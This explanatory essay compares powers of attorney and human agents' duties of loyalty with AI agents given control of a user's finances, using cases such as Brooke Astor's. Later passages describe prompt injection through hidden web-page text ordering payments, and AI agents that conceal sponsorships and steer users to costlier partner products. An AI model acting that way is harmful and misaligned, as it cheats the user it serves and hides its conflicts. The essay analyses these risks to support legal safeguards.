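# Powers of attorney and agents' duties of disclosure as models for authorizing AI agents

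## What a power of attorney is, and why it is compared with authorizing an AI agent

A power of attorney is a document in which one person authorizes another to act for them, for example by paying bills from their account, selling their house or signing their tax return. American law calls the person who gives the authority the principal and the person who receives it the agent (English statutes say "donor" and "attorney"). The agent does not have to be a lawyer and is usually a family member. Within the limits of the document, what the agent signs binds the principal as if she had signed it herself. People make powers of attorney for convenience, such as before a long trip, or in case illness or age leaves them unable to manage their own money.

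Software now does some of this work. An AI agent is usually a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a stored payment card. The user states a goal in plain language, and the program chooses the steps and carries them out. It might compare prices and place an order, fill in a form, answer correspondence, or move money between accounts the user has connected. A person who tells such a program to manage their money has granted something much like a general power of attorney. Courts and legislatures have long dealt with the problems that arise when people grant broad authority they only half understand, and some of their solutions work better than others.

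### Agency, and the document that records it

Lawyers call the relationship behind a power of attorney "agency". The standard American definition comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow, though it is not a statute. Section 1.01 defines agency as the fiduciary relationship that arises when one person (the principal) shows assent that another shall act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the other agrees to do so. A fiduciary is someone legally bound to act loyally for another within a relationship of trust.

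Under that definition, both sides must assent, so writing a cousin's name on a form and putting it in a drawer does not by itself make the cousin an agent. Because the agent acts on the principal's behalf, the agent may not treat the authority as a personal asset. The principal keeps control, so she can continue to give instructions after the grant, and the agent must follow the lawful ones. *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*, by the law professors DeMott and Tan, refers to the principal's *right* of control. This wording is more exact because a principal who never looks at a bank statement still has an agent, even though she has stopped using that right.

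A power of attorney puts the principal's side of this arrangement in writing. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), NCCUSL's model statute for the American states, defines it as a writing or other record that grants an agent authority to act in the principal's place, whether or not it uses the words "power of attorney". The principal must sign it, on paper or electronically, but the agent doesn't have to. Under the Act, an agent can accept the role simply by acting as one. For example, a son who finds the document and uses it to pay the principal's gas bill has accepted the role and its duties.

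Both texts require the agent to be a person, and DeMott and Tan observe that the legal definition does not necessarily fit the "instrumentalities" that commerce calls agents. Who is responsible for software that acts like an agent is a separate and harder question. Below, "agent" alone means a human or corporate agent in the legal sense, and "AI agent" means the software.

### Actual and apparent authority

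Suppose Rosa owns a restaurant and introduces her manager, Tom, to a wine merchant as the man who does the ordering. She later tells Tom privately to spend no more than $500 without asking her. Tom orders $900 of wine anyway.

Tom had no actual authority to place the $900 order. The American Law Institute defines actual authority as covering what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants done, based on what she has said or shown to the agent. After Rosa's warning, Tom could not reasonably believe she wanted the order. But he did have apparent authority, which exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal and that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. The merchant knew only that Rosa had presented Tom as her buyer. So Rosa owes the merchant $900, and her complaint is against Tom, who broke his duty to stay within his actual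 authority.

Now consider a case where Rosa has never spoken to the merchant, and Tom walks in and says he buys for the restaurant. The merchant's belief then rests on Tom's word alone. That is usually not enough to give Tom apparent authority, because otherwise anyone could bind someone else just by confidently claiming to act for them. As DeMott and Tan explain, an agent's own actions cannot create apparent authority unless the principal has, for example, made the agent the only point of contact.

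Rosa's $500 cap was private, so it bound Tom but gave the merchant no warning. A spending limit that a user types into a chat window has the same weakness, because the shop never sees it.

### General, limited, durable and springing powers

A general power covers all or most of the principal's affairs, while a limited power covers a named act or subject, such as signing the sale papers for one flat while the owner is abroad.

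A durable power of attorney continues if the principal loses the ability to manage her own affairs, which the law calls incapacity, whereas an ordinary one ends. For many families, this is the whole reason for having a durable power. The Uniform Act makes every power durable unless the document provides otherwise.

A springing power takes effect only when a stated event occurs, usually the principal's incapacity. It appeals to people who hope never to need it. The drafters at NCCUSL disliked the idea because they thought an agent fit to hold a power later is fit to hold it now, but they allowed it. Of the lawyers surveyed, 61% said their clients preferred powers that take effect immediately, 23% said their clients preferred springing powers, and 89% thought a statute should permit springing powers. Recording Law's *Power of Attorney by State* (2026), an online legal guide, warns that banks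 often delay while they wait for proof that the event has happened.

A single document can be general, durable and effective on signature. That combination gives the agent the most authority and the principal the least chance to notice problems before they cause harm.

### The Uniform Act

Each U.S. state makes its own power of attorney law, and by the early 2000s these laws had diverged. Nearly all the states had once followed a model statute, last amended in 1987, that contained very few rules on how agents should behave. Most had since added their own provisions on gifts, multiple agents, the agent's standard of conduct and many other subjects. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), a body of lawyers whom the state governments appoint to draft model legislation, set out to replace the 1987 statute.

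A survey came first, to find out whether lawyers disagreed or had only lacked a detailed model to copy. It went to the probate and elder-law sections of every state bar association and to several national groups of specialists, and drew 371 responses from 44 jurisdictions. More than 70% of respondents agreed on eleven points, including that an agent should have authority to make gifts only where the document expressly grants it, that the statute should set a default standard of fiduciary duty, that the principal should be free to change that standard, and that there should be remedies both against abusive agents and against banks that refuse a valid power. The survey is good evidence of what specialists thought sensible, but it did not cover what principals understood when they signed, or test whether any of the eleven measures prevents abuse.

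The Act that followed consists mostly of default rules. Section 114, its central provision on conduct, separates duties that no document can remove from duties that the principal may change or drop.

| Duty of an agent who has accepted | Can the document change it? |
|---|---|
| Follow the principal's reasonable expectations so far as the agent actually knows them, and otherwise her best interest | No |
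| Act in good faith, meaning honesty in fact | No |
| Stay within the authority granted | No |
| Act loyally for the principal's benefit | Yes |
| Avoid conflicts of interest that impair impartial judgment | Yes |
| Use the care, competence and diligence usual among agents in similar circumstances | Yes |
| Keep a record of receipts, payments and transactions | Yes |
| Cooperate with whoever makes the principal's health-care decisions | Yes |
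| Try to preserve the principal's estate plan, so far as the agent knows it and it serves her best interest | Yes |

Loyalty and record-keeping are among the duties that a principal can waive. According to the NCCUSL comments, a mother may want her daughter, who is also her agent, to invest some of her money in the daughter's own business, and a rigid duty of loyalty would cast doubt on that transaction. However, a clause excusing the agent from liability has no effect on breaches committed dishonestly, with an improper motive or with reckless indifference to the principal's interest. The scheme is designed for a principal who knows what she is changing. If she simply signs a document that someone else drafted, the drafter in practice decides which defaults to change. Users of AI agents are in a similar position because the provider writes the terms of service.

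AARP's *Estate Planning Documents and Probate*, a policy statement from the American association for older people, reports frequent complaints from caregivers and elder-law attorneys that financial institutions improperly reject powers of attorney. The Act penalizes unjustified refusal and protects those who accept a notarized power in good faith. In return for making them accept, it does not require them to investigate the agent. A bank clerk may refuse a power on suspicion of exploitation, but is not a general check on what the agent does. The drafters relied on three other protections: certain dangerous acts need an express grant, agents owe duties and are liable for breaking them, and a long list of people may ask a court to review what an agent has done. Courts do not routinely monitor agents. AARP says that broad consent, a lack of oversight and unclear duties together make misuse possible.

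The number of states that have adopted the Act depends on whether modified versions count. Recording Law, whose table covers statutes in force on May 31, 2026, lists 28 states and the District of Columbia as adopters and five more states (Alaska, Florida, Maryland, Oklahoma and Texas) as having enacted modified versions. The text accompanying the table, however, treats Florida and Texas as states that have not adopted the Act. The National Notary Association's *MI House Bill 4644*, a note on Michigan's enactment, says "nearly 40" states have some form of it, which is more than Recording Law's two groups combined. A range of 28 to 33 states seems the safest statement for 2026. California, New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania are not among them, so the Act is not the law for a large share of Americans. It is still the best single statement of where American law on the subject has settled, though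 it continues to change. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 398* (2026), approved in April, amended the duty of disclosure in that state's version.

### A mandate of three words

In a hypothetical example, Ana has $12,000 in a current account and $180,000 in savings. She earns $4,000 a month and spends $3,400 of it on bills. She is healthy, busy, and bored by paperwork. She connects an AI agent to both accounts and her email, and types "run my finances."

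Paying the bills is clearly part of what Ana asked for, and moving some of the spare $600 into savings each month probably is too. Beyond that, her instruction is unclear. Plenty of financial advisers would say that $180,000 is too much to leave in cash, and a competent manager might put $100,000 of it into a stock fund. The program might also lock the money into a five-year deposit for a better rate, cancel an insurance policy that looks like poor value, or take out a paid subscription to a budgeting service. None of these is an absurd reading of "run", but it is quite possible that Ana intended none of them. She may be keeping the savings for a house she hopes to buy in the spring.

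The first half of the problem is that a person who tells an AI agent to "run my finances" cannot foresee what she has permitted. People who grant powers of attorney to other people often cannot either. Under the Uniform Act, a principal can grant authority over "real property" or "taxes" by initialing those words on a form, and each label brings in a whole section of the statute that the principal may never read. But a lawyer could explain those sections beforehand, whereas "run my finances" has no such text behind it, and what it covers is worked out only as the program acts.

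The task Ana most likely had in mind needs $3,400 a month, but the access she gave covers $192,000, more than fifty times as much. A human agent can easily have more access than authority. A nephew who holds the bank card, for example, can empty the account even though he has no right to. An AI agent can likewise reach whatever its logins open. The settings of the product and the bank limit what it does with that access, and these limits are firm where they exist. The instruction also limits it, but only as well as the model interprets it.

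The other half of the problem is monitoring the agent afterwards. The NCCUSL drafters set minimum duties because they thought an agent would probably act at times when the principal could not monitor the agent's conduct. They had incapacity in mind, though they meant the rules to cover powers made for convenience too. Ana could read every transaction and every email the program sends, but she wanted to be rid of that chore, and a program that works through the night can take more steps in a week than she would care to check in a month. Although she is able to monitor the program, her position resembles that of an incapacitated principal more than one would expect.

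Suppose Ana had instead signed a power of attorney giving her brother general authority over her money. The law would have filled in much that the document left out. He would take on the fixed duties when he paid the first bill. He would have to keep records unless the document excused him, and he could not give her money away unless it expressly allowed gifts. If he broke his duties, he would owe her the amount needed to restore the value of her property. These rules apply to a person, and none of them applies to the program itself. Ana instead has the provider's terms, the limits that the settings allow, and the general law of contract and consumer protection.

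Ana's brother would also have known about the house. The first of the fixed duties, to follow the principal's expectations so far as the agent knows them, depends heavily on unwritten knowledge that a relative has picked up over the years. An AI agent with access to her email may or may not have learned about the house, and Ana cannot easily tell which before the money moves.

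## How broad powers of attorney have been abused

A general power would also have let Ana's brother take the money she was saving for a house. Some relatives do steal this way, and they use similar methods. An agent may make gifts to himself, change who inherits, mix the principal's money with his own, pay himself too much, or keep using a power that has ended.

### How agents take the money

Gifts are hard to judge because relatives often give each other money. *Addressing Power of Attorney Abuse* (Keilitz, Hannaford-Agor and Hann, 2013) draws on interviews with 16 American specialists in elder law and financial exploitation. The researchers heard that many agents continue the principal's habits, such as giving grandchildren birthday money or donating regularly to a charity, and this may not be abuse. Disputes start when the document leaves unclear whether the agent may make gifts, which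 is one reason the Uniform Act requires an express grant. One lawyer who acts as a public guardian said she settles cases about self-serving gifts instead of litigating them, unless the document explicitly prohibits gifts.

An agent can also change who receives the principal's money when she dies, without moving the money itself. Changing the beneficiary of a pension or life insurance policy takes only a short form, and the principal has little reason to notice because the change costs her nothing while she is alive. Changing a will is harder because the principal normally has to sign it herself, so the agent has to influence her instead of signing for her.

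Mondaq's *Financial Abuse, Undue Influence, And The Lessons Of Naidoo v Barton* describes the case of David Barton, an English care-home owner who held a power of attorney over his parents' affairs. His parents transferred their shares in the family business to him in 1992, and in 1998 they made wills that left him everything and their other children nothing. To an outsider, he looked like a devoted son who managed complicated affairs for ageing parents. In 2023 the High Court found that he had abused their trust and set aside the 1998 will.

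Mixing funds makes theft hard to prove. Legal 500's *Could An Attorney Be Misusing Their Powers?* (2026) explains that agents in England must keep the principal's money separate from their own. Suppose a son withdraws $300 in cash every week for his mother's shopping and spends half of it on himself. He takes $7,800 a year, and her bank statements look the same as if he were honest. Keilitz and colleagues list frequent cash withdrawals, instead of cheques to named suppliers, among the signs that an agent may be taking the principal's money.

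An agent may be entitled to some payment for his work, but if he also controls the principal's bank account, he has a conflict of interest in deciding how much.

Finally, a power of attorney can end while the document still looks valid. Under the NCCUSL's Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a husband's authority over his wife's affairs ends by default once divorce proceedings begin. But the Act still protects a bank that accepts the document in good faith without knowing that the authority has ended. A former agent with an old copy may therefore be able to keep withdrawing money until somebody tells the bank.

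### Anthony Marshall and Brooke Astor's money

Brooke Astor, a New York philanthropist, inherited millions of dollars in cash and real estate when her husband died in 1959. From 1978 her son, Anthony Marshall, ran the office that managed her finances. When an appeals court reviewed Marshall's criminal convictions in *People v Marshall*, Justice Clark (2013) recounted what had happened.

Doctors diagnosed Astor with mild Alzheimer's disease in late 2000 and with moderate dementia the following April. In 2003 Marshall began pressing her longtime lawyer to help him get a larger share of her assets. Francis Morrissey, a lawyer Marshall had hired, helped get the longtime lawyer dismissed, and Marshall then used his mother's power of attorney to hire a replacement. The new lawyer drafted an amendment to Astor's will that gave Marshall outright what remained of her estate after specific bequests,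 with no requirement that any of it go to charity. Astor signed it in January 2004, after a 20-minute meeting with a man she had never met. The power of attorney let Marshall choose the lawyer who drafted the amendment, so he never had to sign a will in her name. In March Morrissey produced another amendment, and the jury later found that he had forged her signature on it.

Marshall also used the power more directly, and prosecutors presented evidence that he took more than $2 million through it in 2005. He gave himself a retroactive pay rise and bought a 55-foot yacht with his mother's money. He also charged her for the yacht captain's wages, the expenses of his wife's property in Maine, and the salary of a social secretary who, prosecutors said, was really working for his theatre company.

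On appeal, Marshall argued that under the law at the time, the power of attorney had allowed him to make unlimited gifts to himself. The judges replied that New York's highest court had since reversed the decision he relied on. In any case, the most serious charge concerned his pay, not gifts. To justify the pay rise, he cited a clause that let him conduct "business operating transactions" on his mother's behalf. The judges did not decide how much that clause covered. Prosecutors only had to show that he had not acted in good faith and that the rise was against his mother's interests, and the judges saw no reason to overturn the jury's conclusion that he had abused his power.

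The jury acquitted Marshall on two counts and convicted him on the rest, including grand larceny in the first degree. In December 2009 the trial judge gave him one to three years in prison, the minimum sentence. The appeals court upheld that sentence and Morrissey's conviction in March 2013, but threw out one of Marshall's larceny counts. It disagreed with the jury that the payment involving the secretary was theft, because Astor had supported her son's theatre ventures and no evidence suggested that the secretary had neglected her work for Astor.

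### How often it happens

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often agents abuse their powers. The evidence is mainly professionals' impressions and official counts of complaints.

Sources disagree about how common abuse is. Boxx (2001), in *The Durable Power of Attorney's Place in the Family of Fiduciary Relationships*, called it "an admittedly rare occurrence" and cited a 1995 questionnaire to members of the American College of Trust and Estate Counsel, an association of estate lawyers. ElderLawAnswers' *AARP Report Says States Have Ability to Curb Power of Attorney Abuse* (2008) described misuse as apparently on the rise. According to the same article, AARP said that adult protective services and criminal justice professionals were reporting "an explosion" of cases. Estate lawyers mostly meet clients who have paid for advice, while social workers in adult protective services meet people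 after something has gone wrong.

In a December report mostly about statutes, AARP (2008) found that a large majority of states lacked protections for people who grant financial powers, and it urged states to adopt the Uniform Act. Pennsylvania Fiduciary Litigation (2009), a legal blog, adds that AARP and American Bar Association staff, with an advisory committee, identified 21 provisions of the Act that protect against abuse or promote autonomy. Counting the provisions missing from state law shows how exposed principals were, but not how many lost money.

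Wider research on elder financial abuse doesn't show how much of it involves powers of attorney. Keilitz and colleagues found that most criminal justice agencies do not record misuse of a power of attorney separately from credit card fraud or the emptying of a joint account. They cite a Utah study that put annual losses from all elder financial exploitation at between $68 million and $300 million, depending on what share of cases the researcher assumed were reported. Neither figure isolates losses involving powers of attorney.

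City of London Police identified 764 reports of misuse of powers of attorney in the financial year 2025/26, with reported losses of £34.6 million, according to *Trusted family members, friends, and carers stole £51 million from pensioners*. The wider category, fraud by people who abuse a position of trust, had 3,812 reports and £93.8 million in reported losses. Powers of attorney accounted for a fifth of the reports but 37% of the reported losses, averaging about £45,000 a report against £19,000 for the rest. A few very large cases could account for much of that difference. All of these reports are allegations, not findings of fraud.

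The fullest figures come from the *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). The Office of the Public Guardian (OPG), a government agency, registers durable powers of attorney in England and Wales and investigates complaints about the people who hold them. It also supervises deputies, whom a court appoints to manage the affairs of someone who has lost capacity. Its investigation figures cover attorneys and deputies together.

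| Office of the Public Guardian, 2025/26 | Number | What the number represents |
|---|---|---|
| Powers on the register | 10,620,245 | Powers granted, whether or not anyone is using them |
| Concerns raised | 13,183 | Suspicion |
| Concerns accepted for investigation | 3,645 | Suspicion that the Office decided to pursue |
| Investigations closed | 2,982 | All outcomes together |
| Closed with court action | about 390 (13%) | Cases the Office thought strong enough for a judge |
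| Closed by other means | about 150 (5%) | For example, a request for a revised account |
| Closed with no further action | about 2,450 (82%) | No evidence, or a problem already resolved |

The 3,645 accepted concerns amount to roughly one investigation for every 2,900 registered powers. This ratio does not measure the rate of abuse, because some investigations are of deputies or people who turn out to be innocent, and the register includes powers that the agent has never needed to use. The Office can investigate only when the person concerned lacks capacity, and its oversight ends when that person dies.

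The Office puts problems that it resolved in the same category as complaints without evidence, so the 82% of accepted suspicions in that category were not all baseless. In one example, a care home served an eviction notice on a resident whose fees had gone unpaid. Her agents had stolen nothing but were struggling to decide whether to sell her house. The Office closed the case once they agreed to defer the payment instead.

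The trend is also hard to interpret. *Financial abuse on the rise* (Caldwell, 2019) reported 2,883 investigations in 2018/19 and 721 applications to the court to censure or remove agents, up from 465 the year before. Improper gifts were one of the main reasons. The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2023 to 2024* reported 3,647 investigations, and the number has stayed near that level since. But court applications fell to 431 in 2025/26, even though that figure includes cases about deputies. Part of the drop from 509 the year before reflects a change in procedure. When many cases involve the same agent or deputy, the Office now usually files a few test cases first and the others later.

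### Why abuse stays hidden, and who finds it

A dishonest agent's transactions usually look like an honest agent's, because the bank sees a valid power of attorney and a signature that it allows. New York Appellate Digest's *Signing Checks Pursuant to a Power of Attorney Cannot Amount to Forgery* (2013) describes how a man named Ippolito signed a woman's name on her cheques without indicating that he was acting under a power of attorney. New York's highest court agreed that his 40 convictions for possessing forged instruments could not stand, because the power of attorney had given him unlimited authority to sign her name.

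A power of attorney does not excuse everything an agent does. In *People v Alligood* (published by FindLaw), a daughter used six of her father's pension cheques to pay her rent while he was in long-term hospital care. She relied on a power of attorney he had signed three years earlier, but the court upheld her convictions for grand larceny and for possessing forged instruments. Even so, someone had to notice the misuse before she could be prosecuted.

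The principal is often the person least able to notice the abuse. Dementia, for example, can stop her from checking a bank statement. City of London Police found references to dementia in 337 of the abuse-of-trust reports. A relative who does notice may have to accuse a brother or a daughter, which many families would prefer to avoid. Peter King, a partner at the law firm that obtained the 2018/19 figures, told Caldwell that they were probably "just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but nobody can measure how much abuse goes unreported.

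No official routinely checks what agents do, so detecting abuse depends on the principal's relatives, friends and carers, and on social services. Keilitz and colleagues report that abuse is most often discovered when someone challenges the power of attorney directly, asks a court to appoint a guardian, or complains to adult protective services. Abuse can also be the cause of an eviction or debt case. If an elderly tenant has always paid on time and now owes months of rent, the judge should ask who controls her money.

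By then the money may be gone. In one English case, a local authority raised concerns that a woman's agents were neglecting her and giving away her money. The agents gave the Office no accounts, so it obtained records from her banks and found she was already in debt. She had also suffered significant injuries. The court revoked both of her powers of attorney and appointed a deputy. Investigations in 2025/26 took an average of 198 working days, about nine months, against a target of 70 working days.

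Courthouse News reports that Marshall's son, Philip, brought the first allegations against him in 2006, more than two years after the disputed changes to the will. A grand jury indicted Marshall in November 2007, three months after Astor died at 105. Although Astor was one of the best-connected women in New York, the case depended on her grandson's willingness to go to court against his father.

### What powers of attorney spare people

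For most families a power of attorney is still worth having. The law ended an ordinary power when the principal became incapacitated, because it assumed that an agent acts at the principal's direction. Before durable powers existed, relatives therefore often had to ask a court to appoint a guardian. A durable power can do much of what a guardianship does for the cost of a form. Boxx calls guardianship cumbersome, intrusive and expensive, and cites an estimate that setting one up cost at least $10,000 in 1972.

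Most agents are probably unpaid relatives, although the evidence is thin. When American drafters debated the first model statute on durable powers in the 1960s, those who favoured lenient rules assumed the typical agent would be an unpaid family member. The Legal 500 guide says the vast majority of agents in England are diligent and honest, but this is a practitioner's impression rather than a count.

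Safeguards can also do harm if they discourage such people from serving. The specialists whom Keilitz and colleagues interviewed wanted powers of attorney to stay cheap and out of court. They feared that intrusive monitoring, or accusations from disgruntled relatives, would leave fewer people willing to serve and more principals under guardianship. This argument gives little support for leniency toward the provider of an AI agent, which is a business that charges for its product.

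### Which routes are open to an AI agent

Marshall wanted a yacht and a larger inheritance. The program that manages Ana's money has no rent to pay and cannot inherit from her, so it lacks the ordinary motives for theft. The nearest equivalent might be the program spending her money on extra computing time to finish a task, but that would look more like an unapproved expense than a gift to itself. Ana could still lose money in most of the ways described above, through a mistake by the program, a trick by an outsider or a decision by the provider.

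The program could also cause harm by mistake. If Ana's sister pays her $2,000 to pass on to a landlord, the program could move it into Ana's savings, mixing two people's funds. While updating Ana's address with her pension company, it might also overwrite the name of her beneficiary, and nobody would find out until she died. If she stops using the program but her bank still honours the old connection, next month's $600 transfer will go out anyway. The bank wouldn't know that the authority had ended, just as it wouldn't know if a former agent presented an old copy of a power of attorney.

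An outsider, who is neither the AI agent nor its provider, can steal by deceiving the agent, much as a con man might deceive an honest nephew. He could send Ana a false invoice in her builder's name, or hide text in a web page instructing any program that reads it to send a payment to his account. The second trick is known as prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page both as text, and can mistake the page's contents for instructions.

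The closest parallel to Marshall's pay rise is a program that serves its provider's interests. If a fund pays the provider 0.5% a year on whatever its customers invest, and the program moves $100,000 of Ana's savings into that fund, the provider earns $500 a year. The investment may be sensible, and it falls within "run my finances" at least as clearly as Marshall's rise fell within "business operating transactions". The human motives here belong to the people who decide how the product behaves, and their decision affects every customer at once. A dishonest relative can usually steal from only one person, but if a provider takes an unnecessary $5 from each of a million customers, hardly any of them will notice and the provider will make $5 million.

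These causes should be considered separately because the case against Marshall depended on good faith. If the program simply made a mistake, there may be no bad faith. If an outsider tricked it, the outsider acted in bad faith. If the provider steered it, the evidence of bad faith will be in the provider's contracts and design decisions. Whatever the cause, Ana's bank statement would show the same payment from her account, made with her own login.

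## Deciding who answers for an AI agent's duties

Suppose the program puts $100,000 of Ana's savings into the fund that pays the program's provider $500 a year, and nobody tells her about the commission. The fund charges her 0.9% a year, while a nearly identical one charges 0.2%, so she pays $700 a year more than she needs to. If her brother had done this under a power of attorney and kept the $500, she could have sued him for breach of the duty of loyalty, unless the document excused him. A court could have made him hand over the commission and compensate her for the extra fees. With an AI agent, she must first work out whether anyone owed her a duty of loyalty.

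Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give a smaller example. A user asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and pays $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent would breach the duty of loyalty by doing this. Riedl and Desai argue that AI companies' main training aims, which are to make models helpful, honest and harmless, leave out loyalty. An AI agent can be helpful by completing the purchase, honest by reporting the true price, and harmless by offending nobody, and still cost its user an extra $25.

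### Why a duty needs a person

A duty of loyalty protects Ana only if someone can owe it and be held liable for breaching it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that, under section 1.04 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a principal or agent must be an individual, a government body, or an organization or other entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. A company qualifies, but the drafters wrote in a comment to that section that "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". They added that, at present, programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

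Kolt thinks the words "at present" leave room for a different rule later. The drafters also cited only one article in support and ignored earlier work that pointed the other way. Matthew Scherer, one of the dissenters Kolt cites, observes that under agency law, agents are expected to have intelligence and discretion, and sometimes to defy their instructions. That description fits an AI agent better than a simple tool such as a typewriter. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest that the case for applying agency law grows with a program's autonomy.

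Simon Chesterman's objection to giving AI programs the legal status of agents, which Kolt also quotes, seems decisive for now. A principal is generally not liable for what an agent does without actual or apparent authority. When Tom, the restaurant manager, orders wine without either, the merchant can at least pursue Tom. If Tom were a program with the legal status of an agent, the restaurant would still escape liability, and the merchant would have a claim against something that owns nothing. So the legal status would fail when people most need it, after the program has gone beyond its instructions.

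A legislature could give software legal personality and let it hold its own money, as it does with companies. But whoever set up such an entity would choose how much money to put in it, so a provider that funded each program with $1,000 might claim to have limited its liability to $1,000.

### Contracts that software makes

Statutes on electronic commerce do not treat software as a person. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which NCCUSL published in 1999 and nearly every American state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts or answers a transaction without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a binding contract between their users even if neither user knew the terms. Although the Act calls the program an agent, it treats it as a tool that owes no duties.

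UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, took a similar approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the parties to a contract have agreed on something else, what an automated system does counts as the act of the person who uses it. (A model law has no force until a country enacts it.)

Under these rules, Ana has bought the fund, and she cannot get out of the purchase merely because she never saw the order. That is fair to a seller who had no way of knowing what she wanted. But the rules cover only the two parties to a contract, so they give Ana no claim against the company that supplied the program.

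Treating software as a tool can also help consumers. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, mention the Air Canada chatbot that promised a passenger a better price than the airline wanted to offer. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024. The chatbot was clearly the airline's tool, because the airline had put it on its own website to deal with its customers. Ana's program has two users in a sense, because she gives it goals, while the provider runs it, updates it and arranged the commission. The Restatement's phrase "the persons who use them" does not settle which of the two should answer when their interests conflict.

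### Why suing the software would achieve nothing

Kolt uses agency law and the economic theory of delegation to identify what can go wrong with AI agents, without claiming that the law applies to them directly. The article finds three familiar problems. The user often cannot judge the program's abilities beforehand or its work afterwards. She also has to leave it a good deal of discretion. An instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, for example, doesn't specify which website, what to sell or how to market it. Finally, the program may not be loyal. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that current AI agents pursue interests of their own, but profit-making companies build them, so even a program without such interests may serve someone other than its user.

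Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work. Ana could promise her brother a tenth of her investment earnings, which would give him a reason to avoid expensive funds. The same promise to a program would change nothing because, as Kolt quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, "robots don't necessarily care about money". The philosopher Matthew Oliver points out that building a program that did care about its own money would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control.

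Monitoring has limits too, because an AI agent may act faster than anyone can check and in ways nobody expected. A second AI agent could watch the first, but it could fail in the same ways. Fines, prison and disgrace do not deter software. Kolt adds that many failures come from incompetence, which better incentives would not cure even in a person.

Ana would therefore gain nothing by suing the program, but the same reasoning is much weaker when applied to the provider, which cares a great deal about money. Kolt acknowledges this in a note, citing Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira's argument that makers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to reputational damage. The commission in Ana's case is a business decision made for $500 per customer, so a credible threat of losing more than that should discourage it. Incentives are less likely to help if the program simply misunderstood her, because the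 provider may not know how to prevent that.

To decide who should pay, Kolt would ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. Both tests point to Ana's provider, which signed the deal with the fund and can change the program. It is less clear what duty the provider would have broken. Kolt discusses a presumption of disloyalty, under which an AI agent would have to justify its choices as serving the user. This would help Ana, who cannot see why the program chose that fund. But Kolt argues that AI agents should serve wider social interests as well as their users'. Kolt also leaves open whether the companies that build AI agents may expect them to serve the companies' commercial interests to some extent, and a provider's lawyer would cite that open question in its defense.

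### What software design can prevent

Desai and Riedl start from the same body of law but are more hopeful. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and ask how engineers could do both. Much of their answer relies on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program requests an action from another. The receiving program can refuse the request.

When Tom ignored Rosa's $500 limit, she could only complain afterwards. If Ana's bank rejects any transfer above $500 from her AI agent, a $900 transfer fails, regardless of how the program interprets her wishes. Desai and Riedl call such controls "arguably stronger" than the discipline that law imposes on a human agent, and they are right about spending caps. They also want AI agents to explain their actions, both after a mistake and in advance, while the user can still stop them.

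The fund purchase would still pass most of these checks, because the fund is genuine, the login is Ana's, and the amount is within what she allowed. Limiting what a program can do doesn't determine whose interests it serves within those limits. Desai and Riedl find that current computer science lacks duties of loyalty and rules on conflicts of interest, and they want developers to train models to follow them.

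Ana's difficulty is that the company that decides how the program behaves also earns the commission. If the company doesn't train the program to be loyal, she cannot sue it for failing to follow a recommendation in a law journal. She would have a stronger case if the company had advertised the program as loyal, because she could then argue that the advertisement was false.

### Several companies, and several possible defendants

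Ana deals with one provider, but other companies may have shaped what she uses. One trains the language model, another may run it on its servers, and a third may build the application, including the "system prompt" (standing instructions to the model that users normally never see). In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that this arrangement does not fit agency law, which expects one agent to answer to one principal. No single company here fills the legal role of agent, and the user has no contract with most of them.

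The preference for the partner's fund could enter at any of these stages. Cheong and colleagues cite tests by Wu and colleagues (2026) of 23 language models that gave shopping recommendations. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship, and they promoted services such as payday loans when the system prompt told them to. They did this through omission and framing rather than outright lies. A sentence in the system prompt, which the user cannot read, may therefore be enough to make a product disloyal, even if the model has had no special training.

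Proving who was at fault could therefore be hard. The same bad recommendation might result from careless testing, a risk the company knew about, or a deliberate trade-off to avoid something worse. Cheong and colleagues argue that outsiders usually cannot tell these apart without internal logs and developers' instructions. They also reject applying *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. Under that rule, courts ask whether an employee was doing the job or pursuing some purpose of his own, a distinction that doesn't suit software because it has no personal life outside its job.

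These objections matter more for mistakes than for commissions. If the program overwrites the beneficiary of Ana's pension, the cause might lie in the model, the application or the pension company's website, and each company can blame the others. A commission leaves a payment record, so whoever receives the $500 is the obvious defendant. That company arranged the deal itself, so nobody needs to ask whether the program acted outside its job. Finding out about the payment is harder for Ana than identifying whom to sue.

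Cheong and colleagues also warn against demanding undivided loyalty from AI agents, because a program that ignored its provider's safety rules whenever its user asked would be dangerous. They are right about the danger, but human agents have never owed that kind of loyalty, since they need not obey unlawful instructions. A provider can refuse to let its product help with fraud without taking a secret commission from Ana's savings.

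Most proposals treat the provider as working for Ana, but Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, treats it as a second boss. Lee calls developers "shadow principals", with persistent and extensive but hidden influence over a program that supposedly acts for its user. This fits the commission rather well. Under the Restatement, however, an agent may not serve principals with conflicting interests unless all of them give informed consent. If a human stockbroker had secretly taken orders from the fund's manager, Ana would sue the stockbroker. Here the program is in the stockbroker's place, so her claim would again be against software. Lee accepts that current agency law lacks the tools to deal with developers in this role, and would adapt the law instead of abandoning it.

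### Making the provider a fiduciary

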